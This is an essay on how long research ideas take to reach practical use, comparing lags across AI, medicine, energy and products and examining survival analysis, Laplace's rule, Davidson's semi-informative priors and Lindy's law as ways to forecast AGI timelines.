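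Convolutional networks had a working application much earlier. The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) read digits from US postcodes with a 1% error rate, after rejecting about 9% as too uncertain. By 1998 banks were using a cheque reader based on the same approach. Its makers' paper gives the workload as several million cheques a day in the abstract and millions a month in the introduction.

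The method then stalled on larger and more complex images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares the 1998 network with AlexNet and finds few differences in design. The older one had seven layers and AlexNet had eight, but the number of parameters had grown from 60,000 to 60 million. Two GPUs trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

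AlexNet also had far more images to learn from. Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Li first planned to hire students to label them and calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs cut that to two years. In the 2012 contest, which used about 1.4 million of the pictures, AlexNet's first five guesses included the correct label 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

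Data alone had not been enough. ImageNet came out in 2009, but the winners in 2010 and 2011 used an older method that barely improved on earlier work. Computing power alone was sometimes enough. By September 2012, before AlexNet's victory, another of the Schmidhuber group's GPU-trained networks had won four contests in a row without ImageNet, on tasks such as reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs. ImageNet's millions of pictures were probably needed most for recognising everyday objects, which vary much more in appearance than road signs.

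### Did breakthroughs wait for data?

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross thinks lack of data has usually limited AI progress. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), he compared how long six advances took to follow their key algorithm and their key dataset.

| Advance | Algorithm | Years since | Dataset | Years since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
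| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's translation software, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from the web and news | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

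The averages are about 18 years for the algorithms and just under 3 for the datasets. Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist in old papers, and that building good datasets could speed up AI roughly tenfold.

The comparison is lopsided because he dates the algorithms from an early version and some of the datasets from a late one. Many of Watson's documents came from Wikipedia, which began in 2001, but he counts from an update in 2010. Counting from 2001 would raise the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result, so the gap of zero years measures how quickly Google used its own data.

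The algorithms could also be dated earlier. If convolutional networks began in 1979, GoogLeNet's lag is 35 years, not 25. NegaScout refines alpha-beta pruning, a search method that Schmidhuber dates to 1959. Counting from then, Deep Blue's lag would be 38 years instead of 14. Both changes widen the gap, so we can be more confident about its direction than its size.

Some of the cases are doubtful for other reasons. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 system as human-level at spontaneous speech, but Microsoft announced reaching that level on recorded telephone conversations in 2016. Deep Blue benefited from its collection of games, but it won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second on custom chips. The Atari "dataset" is a simulator in which a program generates its own training data by playing.

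A short lag also does not prove that data caused the breakthrough, since whichever ingredient arrives last will have the shortest lag. The GPU model used to train AlexNet went on sale in 2010, two years before the contest, so a similar essay could have argued that chips mattered more than algorithms. Wissner-Gross drew his six cases from the most publicised advances of the previous 30 years, which leaves out datasets that went unused or that researchers used without a breakthrough.

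Still, other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different cases. Computers became good at finding faces in photographs around 2000, when three algorithms performed about equally well. Computer vision researcher Alexei Efros attributes the advance to better data, particularly the addition of pictures without faces, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* extends the argument to LLMs and credits each of their four big breakthroughs to a new source of data.

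The main evidence on the other side concerns progress after a breakthrough. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied more than a hundred image-recognition models from the previous decade and found that every nine months, better algorithms improved performance as much as doubling the computing budget would. Over ten years, that pace would be equivalent to multiplying the budget by about 10,000. This finding is compatible with a weaker version of Wissner-Gross's claim, because an algorithm can be decades old before the data and chips it needs are available, and then improve quickly.

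### From paper to product in under a year

Some recent training methods reached products within months. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a way to train an LLM by trial and error. The older algorithm behind ChatGPT uses a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO dispenses with that network. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and each answer gets a rating of

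*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, which it released on 20 January 2025, 11 months after the paper that introduced the method. A week later, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The basic idea of favouring outputs that score better than average is much older. Ronald Williams described a version for neural networks in 1992, 33 years before R1.

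Muon, a rule for how far to adjust each of a network's parameters during training, came into use even faster. Keller Jordan described it in December 2024, after using it to set speed records for training small language models. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published tests in which Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard method. Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, adding a safeguard because training became unstable at that size. It released the model in July 2025, seven months after Jordan's description.

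Both methods replaced one part of an existing system. DeepSeek and Moonshot could keep their network designs, chips and most of their data, and they could tell within weeks whether the new part was better. These lags are good evidence of how long improvements to LLMs take, but much weaker evidence of how long a method that replaces LLMs would take.

### Ideas that never led to general ability

The six ideas in the first table were chosen because they matter in the 2020s, and an earlier list would have reflected what was working then. Schmidhuber points out that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving, logic programming and rule-based expert systems. One from the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines (the method that won the first two ImageNet contests), probabilistic reasoning and evolutionary computation.

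Expert systems seemed for a while to be the most promising approach to AI. Enthusiasm for them drove interest in AI to its twentieth-century peak in the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They were also commercially useful. From 1980, for example, Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. Work on the first expert system began in 1965, so judged by that use, the idea took about 15 years to succeed, though it never led to general ability.

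Cyc was the most persistent attempt to go further. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge, such as the fact that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24 million rules and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Companies have paid to use it, but after 42 years it has not produced anything close to general intelligence.

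LeCun and colleagues suggested one reason in 1998, when they argued that speech and handwriting vary too much for anyone to build an accurate recogniser entirely by hand. Everyday knowledge probably varies at least as much. Supporters of Cyc could reply that neural networks also looked like a failure after 40 years, and in 1998 nobody could have ruled out a similar revival for hand-built knowledge. Cyc's lag to general ability is therefore censored at 42 years. The lag for evolutionary computation, which Schmidhuber traces to 1954, is censored at 72 years.

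## How much of the spread in lags comes from the method?

The lags so far run from a few years to most of a century, but researchers chose different start points, end points and cases. The table compares the main figures. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) followed a set of promising papers forward for about 20 years. Its figure, in the last row, is the only one in the table that takes failures into account.

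| Field | Start | End | Sample | Result | Failures counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Publication that made the drug possible | US approval | First-in-class drugs, 1999–2013 | 22 years (median) | No |
| Medicine | Rapid growth of research on the drug's target | US approval | 102 drugs, 2010–14 | 36 years (median) | No |
| Medicine | Choice of a treatment or measure to test | UK introduction | Seven cases | 18 to 54 years | No |
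| Energy | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Four ways of generating electricity | 43 years (median) | No |
| Products | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Nine consumer and end-use products | 27 years (median) | No |
| Products | Invention | First sale | 30 new kinds of product | 26 to 30 years (mean) | No |
| Products | Last academic finding needed | First sale | Products and processes based on recent research | 7 years (mean) | No |
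| Computing | Concept formulation | Start of popularisation | 14 software technologies | 17 years (mean) | No, and eight were unfinished |
| Computing | Research paper | First patent citation | Papers on human-computer interaction | 10.4 years (mean) | Not in the average |
| AI | Conception | First practical use | Six ideas behind modern systems | 12 years (median) | No |
| AI | Transformer paper | ChatGPT | One case | 5 years | No |
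| Medicine | Promising laboratory paper | Licensed use | 101 papers, 1979–83 | 5% licensed after about 20 years | Yes |

Some of the widest gaps between estimates are within a single field. For products, the average time to first sale is either 7 years or 26 to 30 years, depending on when the count starts. A comparison between fields means little unless both are measured between the same start and end points.

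### Matching the start and end points

The easiest stage to match runs from the first working version to the first sale, approval or routine use. Its median is about 8 years for the six AI ideas. For drugs, Morris and colleagues report an estimate of 11.5 years from the first synthesis of the chemical to US approval. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the median from prototype to market was 12 years for consumer and end-use products and 24 years for ways of generating electricity.

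Three of these four figures are within four years of one another, and with only six AI ideas, the gap between AI and the others could easily be chance. Electricity is still slower, partly because we count only sales of power to a particular country's grid. If we measured to the first commercial sale anywhere, which was 1955 for silicon solar cells and 1970 for large combined-cycle gas plants, the median for electricity would fall to 19.5 years. That is still well above the rest, although the median is based on four technologies.

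Another matched comparison uses the time from a paper's publication to its first citation in a patent, which researchers have measured in several fields. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) gives the figures for physics, chemistry and engineering, and *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) gives the biomedical figure.

| Field | Mean years to first patent citation |
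|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 9.6 |
| Human-computer interaction | 10.4 |
| Engineering and computer science | 11.8 |
| Chemistry | 12.4 |
| Physics | 13.7 |

Biomedicine has the shortest lag, despite its reputation for slowness. One reason is that companies usually patent a drug before they test it in people, so the count stops before the long trials begin. Another is that van Raan studied only "Sleeping Beauties", papers that other scientists hardly cited for ten years and then cited often, and patents were probably slow to cite them too. Even with these differences in the samples, the fastest and slowest fields are only about four years apart. The standard deviation within each field is five to seven years, so a paper's field is a poor predictor of its lag.

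Hong Kong's 2020 assessment of university research covered the widest range of subjects. Universities submitted case studies of research that had affected the outside world, and a consultancy measured the lags in 264 of them, according to Phipps's *17 years from research to impact*. The average lag was 19 years for clinical dentistry, 16.5 for philosophy, 12.2 for clinical medicine and 7 for planning and surveying. Trials and regulators can't explain why philosophy took longer than medicine. With 41 subject areas, there were only about six cases in each, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the ranking. The assessment also accepted research only from a limited period, and the judges had rated all 264 cases highly.

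Most of the differences between fields therefore shrink when lags are measured between matching start and end points. The clearest difference that remains is that electricity was slow.

### Counting the failures

Matching the dates does nothing about selection on success. Suppose that 100 research programmes start in the same year, that 25 of them ever deliver, and that half of those 25 do so by year 24. A historian who studies the 25 successes will correctly report a median lag of 24 years. But the chance that any one of the original programmes delivers within 24 years is

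P(delivers by year 24) = P(ever delivers) × P(by year 24, if it ever delivers) = 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Treating the median as even odds gives 50%, which is four times the correct figure. Backward tracing can supply only the second factor in this formula.

*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) gives similar numbers for medicine: only 25% of promising basic papers had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, and success, when it comes, takes a median of 24 years. The figures come from different studies with different end points, so multiplying them gives an illustration rather than an estimate.

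The 25% is a rounded result from the forward cohort. The 24-year median comes from a later study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, described in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. They started with treatments that had become famous between 1990 and 2004 and worked backwards to the first paper or patent on each. A treatment counted as famous if at least one study claiming a benefit had more than 1,000 citations. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first drug of the same class raised the median to 27 years.

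A treatment's fame was a poor sign that it worked. The median lag was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits later research contradicted or found to be smaller, and about 17 years for the others. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited it with implausibly large benefits. The overall median therefore combines the lags of new treatments that worked and old substances that briefly seemed to work.

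For the forward cohort, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles published between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002, 19 to 23 years after publication.

| Outcome by October 2002 | Technologies, out of 101 |
|---|---|
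| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Some of the other 96 could still win a licence after 2002. If, as the drug studies suggest, half of successful drugs win approval within 22 years of the paper that made them possible, then five licences after about 21 years would suggest about ten eventually, or one paper in ten. Even that may be too high, because technologies with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested in people later.

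A low success rate can mean that the ideas were bad or that nobody pursued them. John Ioannidis, who led the team, considers both explanations in *Materializing research promises* and thinks that basic scientists had often made their claims too early. Many researchers instead blame the system for carrying discoveries into the clinic. The strongest predictor of a trial was a company's involvement in the original paper. When a paper had an author who worked in industry, clinical testing came about eight times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 19. Companies may have pushed their own ideas harder, or they may have chosen better ones.

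Stroke research suggests that ideas did not always move forward on merit. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 agents tested in animals. Those that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. Some of the 74 technologies in the cohort without a randomised trial may likewise have been as good as those that got one.

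The odds of reaching a human trial look better when the starting point is later, after a treatment has worked in animals. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* reports on 76 treatments and preventive measures from highly cited animal studies. Randomised trials in people confirmed 37% of them and contradicted 18%, and the other 45% had not been tested in people. So 55% reached a human trial, about twice the share in the cohort of 101. But a successful human trial also brings more citations to the earlier animal study, so choosing highly cited studies probably selects partly for success.

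The largest forward count requires only that a US patent cite the paper, which is a much easier test than a medical licence. Ke followed 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 and found that about 11% had passed this test by 2012. The 9.6-year average lag leaves out the other 89%, which no US patent had cited by then, although even the youngest were about 13 years old.

### Why recent lags look short

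Unfinished cases can also make innovation appear to be speeding up. Suppose that half of all ideas take 10 years to reach use and the other half take 30, and that this never changes. In 2026, a researcher finds that all the ideas from 1990 are in use, with an average lag of 20 years. Among ideas from 2006, only the 10-year ones are in use, so the average is 10. The lag seems to have halved in 16 years, but only because the slower ideas from 2006 haven't had time to reach use.

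Grouping ideas by the year they reach use avoids that error but can introduce another. In the same example, if the same number of ideas start every year, half the ideas that reach use in 2026 are 10-year ideas from 2016 and half are 30-year ideas from 1996. If the number of new ideas instead grows by 3% a year, as the medical literature did between 1980 and 2008, the 2026 group has 1.8 times as many 10-year ideas as 30-year ideas. The average lag falls from 20 years to about 17, again without any idea reaching use faster.

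Van Raan found that the time to a first patent citation had shortened by about five years over a 15-year period, and suggested that inventors were discovering useful papers sooner. He advised caution because the data were widely spread. His patent records end in about 2012, so each group of papers in the table had three fewer years to be cited than the group before it.

| Papers published | Chemistry, mean lag | Engineering and computer science, mean lag | Years of patents available |
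|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 31 |
| 1983–85 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 28 |
| 1986–88 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 25 |
| 1989–91 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 22 |
| 1992–94 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 19 |

In a rough calculation, the end of the records would account for nearly half of the fall in the average lag in chemistry and most of the fall in engineering and computer science. The calculation assumes that true lags never changed and followed a bell curve with the mean and spread of the 1980–82 papers. It then removes every lag longer than 19 years, as the end of the records does for the 1992–94 papers. This lowers the average from 14.7 years to about 12.6 in chemistry, and from 12.4 to about 9.5 in engineering and computer science. Chance could explain much of the remaining fall, because the groups contain only 10 to 30 papers each.

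*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) uses a better method. It measures the share of medical papers that a patent cited within 5 years and within 10 years of publication, which gives old and new papers the same amount of time. For papers that had "slept" for five years, the share cited within 10 years rose from about 50% in the 1980s to almost 100% in the 2000s, and the share cited within 5 years rose from about 25% to 70–80%.

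However, these shares leave out papers that no patent cited, which undoes much of the benefit of the fixed windows. The records ended only about ten years after a 2007 paper came out, so any patent in the records that cited it did so within about ten years. The share for the newest papers therefore had to be close to 100%.

For a fairer test, we can use the published shares to work out what proportion of the papers cited by a patent within 10 years were cited within 5. For the five-year sleepers, that proportion rose from about half in the 1980s to between 70% and 80% in the 2000s, so some of the shortening seems to be real. For papers that slept for ten years, it fell from about half to about 40%, so their lags didn't shorten, though there were far fewer of these papers. The number of patents also grew over the period, which probably leads to earlier first citations even if nobody puts the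 ideas to use any earlier.

Drug trials give a longer series with the same start and end points. Morris and colleagues list two studies of the time from the start of clinical testing to US approval, which found 8.2 years in 1991 and 7.5 in 2003. The figures for drugs approved since 2010 are also about 8 years, so the lag shows no clear trend over three decades.

### Is an average worth computing?

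The distribution of lags is skewed because none can be shorter than zero but a few are extremely long, which pulls the mean above the median. The 13 technologies in the energy study have a mean lag of 36 years and a median of 32, if the LED bulb is counted at its minimum of 24 years. Some medical lags vary far more. In one study that Morris and colleagues reviewed, the middle half of the lags between a treatment's first description and its first specific use spanned 221 years (the interquartile range).

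Researchers sometimes confuse means with medians. Morris and colleagues found a review that had reported another team's means as medians. The difference matters when someone adds up stages. Medians generally do not add up, because the technology with the median time for one stage is usually not the one with the median time for the other. In the energy study, the median time to market and the median time to spread are both 18 years, but the median total is 32 years, not 36. Means do add up, but only if every stage covers the same cases, and the stages behind the 17-year figure in medicine did not.

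Morris and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single average, because the lags vary so much that one number may be neither possible nor desirable, and because averages hide information that could help shorten delays. They would rather see the whole distribution, so that researchers could study what the fastest and slowest cases have in common.

But people who plan research still need an estimate of the lag. Gross and colleagues wanted one because governments have to cut emissions by 2050 and need to know whether a technology still in the laboratory could help in time. They suggest using historical lags to check energy scenarios that assume very fast progress. Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant, who wrote the critique of averages with one other researcher, have themselves needed an estimate to calculate the return on British heart disease research.

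Whether an average lag is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose that half of heart research takes 10 years to help patients and half takes 25, for a mean of 17.5. By estimates that Wooding and Grant helped to make, the faster half would return 13% a year in better health and the slower half 6%. Together they would return about 9.5%, close to the 9% from a uniform 17-year lag, so a government that funds thousands of projects loses little by using the mean. But the mean would mislead someone who needs a particular project to help patients within 12 years. If every project took 17 years, the chance of that would be zero, but in this example it is one half.

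A forecast about a single technology needs the whole distribution of lags, including the programmes that failed. If 75 out of 100 programmes never deliver, the mean lag for all 100 is not finite, and the median programme never delivers. The useful figure is then the share of programmes that have delivered by a given age.

### What survival analysis can repair

Survival analysis is a set of methods for using unfinished cases. Medical statisticians use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment while many of them are still alive. Similarly, if a research programme started 24 years ago and is still running, we know its lag is longer than 24 years. Dropping it from the sample, or treating it as though it had finished at 24 years, makes lags look too short.

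The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the dates at which cases finish and works out the share still unfinished after each one:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *d* is the number of cases that finish at a given age, and *n* is the number that researchers were still following just before that age. The product includes every finishing age up to *t*. An unfinished case counts in *n* until its records stop, then leaves without counting as a success or a failure.

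The 13 technologies in the energy study include one unfinished case, the LED bulb. The LCD television finished at 20 years and the cash machine at 22, so the unfinished share after 22 years is 12/13 × 11/12, or 85%. The LED bulb drops out of the count at 24 years, leaving ten technologies. The lithium-ion battery and the video cassette recorder both finish at 27, which lowers the share to 85% × 8/10, or 68%. It is 59% after 29 years, 51% after 32 and 42% after 39. The median is the age at which the share first drops to half or less, so it moves from 32 years to 39. Because one case can shift the median by seven years, a sample of 13 gives only an imprecise estimate.

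The same method corrects the false acceleration in the example of 10-year and 30-year ideas. Among ideas born in 2006, it would count half as finishing at 10 years and the rest as taking more than 20. The 30-year figure would come from older ideas. The forward cohort hardly needs the correction, because all 101 papers were followed for about the same time.

Survival analysis cannot add cases that nobody recorded. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded, so their list contains no failed rivals of the solar cell or the LCD television.

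The estimate also depends on how a researcher counts abandoned programmes. Suppose ten programmes start together, five close after 5 years, and the other five deliver in year 20. If she enters the closed programmes as unfinished at 5 years, the method assumes that they had the same prospects as the ones that continued, and it estimates that every programme delivers by year 20. If she counts them as programmes that will never deliver, it estimates that 50% do.

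## How does a record of lags become a probability?

Few studies have followed a set of programmes from the start, including those that failed, so AI forecasters have often relied on formulas that need far less data. The simplest needs only the number of years that people have tried and failed.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the general form of his answer. If all *n* cases so far have shown a feature, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the chance that it won't is 1/(*n* + 2). Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

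In 2021 Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. He counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 64 years without success. The rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

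which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson did not believe the 20% figure, because the same rule would have given absurd answers in 1956. With no failures yet on record, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have accepted those odds. The 64 failures since then have corrected only part of that initial overestimate, so the 20% is still too high.

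The answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will also pass without an earthquake. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 52%.

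Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter until their length no longer matters. After *T* years without a success, the chance of *t* more years without one is then

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

For the seismologists this is 50%. For AGI it is 64/80, or 80%, the same as before. The new formula fixes the problem with units but is still too optimistic, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

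### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to add general knowledge about how hard such projects are. His method has four inputs, and one particular choice of them gives Laplace's rule.

| Input | What it controls | Laplace's rule | Davidson's main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first attempt succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How strongly each failure lowers the estimate (more means less) | 1 | 1 |
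| Start time | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 |
| Trial | What counts as one attempt | A year | A year, or a fixed percentage growth in research or computing |

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*m*, the chance of success within the next *k* trials, after *n* failures, is

*k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Setting *m* to 2 gives Laplace's 20%. Setting it to 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

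The record of past lags informs the first-trial probability, which has the largest effect on the result. Davidson gave most weight to a reference class of ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists past achievements, including nuclear power, antibiotics, electrification and the steam engine, and puts their average duration at 78 years. In this model, a first-trial probability of 1/*m* means even odds of success within *m* − 1 years, so an average of 78 years suggests a value between 1/100 and 1/50.

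Davidson then cut the conservative estimate to 1/300, mainly because every item on the list had succeeded. Another weakness of the list biases the estimate downward. The steam engine's entry runs for 148 years, from the first commercial engine to when steam supplied 80% of American power. This measures the time to widespread use, while AGI would count as achieved with the first working system.

Davidson's other reference classes gave similar values. He thought only two past developments, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions, had transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a first-trial probability below 1/130. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year, and he considered this his best data but his least relevant comparison. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability.

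He then measured attempts by effort instead of time. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% increase in cumulative research as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, or roughly 2.6 trials a year. That gives 164 failures by 2020 and 41 more attempts by 2036, for a probability of 41/504, or 8%. For computing power, he counted each 20% increase in the amount used to develop the largest AI system as one trial. Computing was growing so fast that many more trials would fit into the same 16 years.

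| Estimate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, trials as years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| By 2036, trials as research growth | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, trials as computing growth | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| By 2036, weighted average | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2100, weighted average | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The weighted averages include some chance that AGI is impossible, and a high first-trial probability also makes that chance rise too quickly as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and had used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. The rule gives only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 straight failures, so by 2020 she would have been 94% sure that AGI was impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those failures are unsurprising, and her 20% would have risen only to 23%.

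In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson deliberately left out most of what people knew about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and received only annual updates on the number of researchers, the amount of computing and whether AGI existed yet. This person would not know what the best systems could do, how fast they were improving or what problems remained. Davidson meant the resulting probability as a starting point, to be adjusted for the evidence he had left out.

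In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By December 2026, the evidence he left out suggests the figures are too low. If we extend the year-based calculation to the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. It has fallen from 4.2% because six more years have passed without AGI and fewer remain before 2036. Someone who has also seen METR's measurements of LLMs would have little reason to rely on the 2.6% figure.

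### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new AI paradigm. Lindy's law is the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's. Under it, a gap that has lasted *s* years has a 25% chance of ending within another *s*/3 years, a 50% chance within another *s* and a 75% chance within another 3*s*.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes an argument for this rule by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If we know nothing special about the present moment, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's total life, so there is a 50% chance that we are between a quarter and three quarters of the way through. The remaining time is three times the elapsed time at the quarter mark, and a third of it at the three-quarter mark. Gott applied this to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would stand between 2.66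 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

The argument depends on knowing nothing else. Ord shows that the rule overestimates as often as it underestimates even for human lives, if it is applied in every year of each person's life. But it would predict that a ten-year-old will die at 20 and that an 80-year-old will live to 160. Davidson makes a similar objection to Laplace's rule, which would predict that a one-month-old building will last about another month. We expect it to last longer because we know about other buildings.

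Alexander accepts this limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he says the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and offers Lindy's law as the default when we don't understand it. He applies the law to the growth of AI capabilities, which he dates from 2019. After seven years, it gives a 22% chance (2/9) that the trend ends within two more years.

His estimate is for when a new paradigm will be discovered, so development time must be added. Counting from discoveries is also difficult because their importance may take years to become clear. In 2018, few people would have known that the transformer was the successor to the deep-learning breakthrough. The next equally important paper may likewise have appeared in 2024 or 2025, in which case only development time remains.

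The forecaster also has to decide how big an advance to wait for. Alexander's list of landmarks includes deep learning in 2010, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. The rule produces very different results for each.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
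| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Several gaps would be better evidence than one. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over about seven and a half years. They got 52% using only the date of the last one, 62% using the last three, and 56% using the last 14, which go back to 1906. Seismologists agree on which earthquakes belong in that series, but AI researchers have no agreed scale for breakthroughs.

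### From a distribution of lags to a forecast

A forecaster with a set of measured lags can use the whole distribution instead of a single waiting time. As an illustration, suppose that a new AI method, if it works at all, has a median lag of 17 years from conception to a working system, the figure that recurs in medicine and software. Suppose also that the lags are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), which gives them the same kind of skew as real lags.

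In this example, the spread of that bell curve, the log standard deviation, is 0.8, so about half of the successful programmes take between 10 and 29 years. One set of real lags, those of famous medical treatments, has a similar spread. The middle half of those lags ran from 14 to 44 years, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.85.

The chance that a successful programme has delivered by year *t* is

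*F*(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln 17) / 0.8)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For seven years, the value in brackets is −1.11 and the chance is 13%.

A programme that is already four years old has better odds over the next seven years, because it would then be 11. By year 11, 29.3% of successful programmes have delivered. But 3.5% had done so by year 4, and this programme was not among them. Its chance is therefore

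(*F*(11) − *F*(4)) / (1 − *F*(4)) = (29.3% − 3.5%) / 96.5% = 27%

Lindy's law would give the same programme 7/11, or 64%, because it uses only the programme's age. The log-normal forecast is lower because it also uses the lags of other programmes, few of which delivered so early.

The example so far assumes that the method will eventually work, because it uses a median that leaves out failures. If the method instead had a 10% chance of ever working when it was conceived, roughly the rate suggested by the cohort of promising medical papers, its chance of success in the next seven years drops from 27% to about 2.6%.

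If a 42-year-old programme were certain to work eventually, it would have a 28% chance of delivering in the next seven years, about the same as the four-year-old one. But most methods that work would have delivered by then, so the chance that this one will ever work has fallen from 10% to 1.4%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives it a 0.4% chance of delivering in the next seven years.

### One programme against many

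Someone who doubts a particular method may be right to give it a chance of 2.6%, but several groups are usually trying different methods at once. If ten programmes each have a 2.6% chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰ = 23%

Independence is a strong assumption. All ten programmes might need the same missing component, such as a cheaper memory chip or a theory that nobody has worked out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this component stays unavailable for the next seven years, in which case every programme fails. To keep each programme's overall chance of success at 2.6%, its chance if the component arrives must be five times as high, or about 13%. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is then 15%.

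| Chance that a shared obstacle stops everyone | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 93% |
| 50% | 21% | 50% |
| 80% | 15% | 20% |

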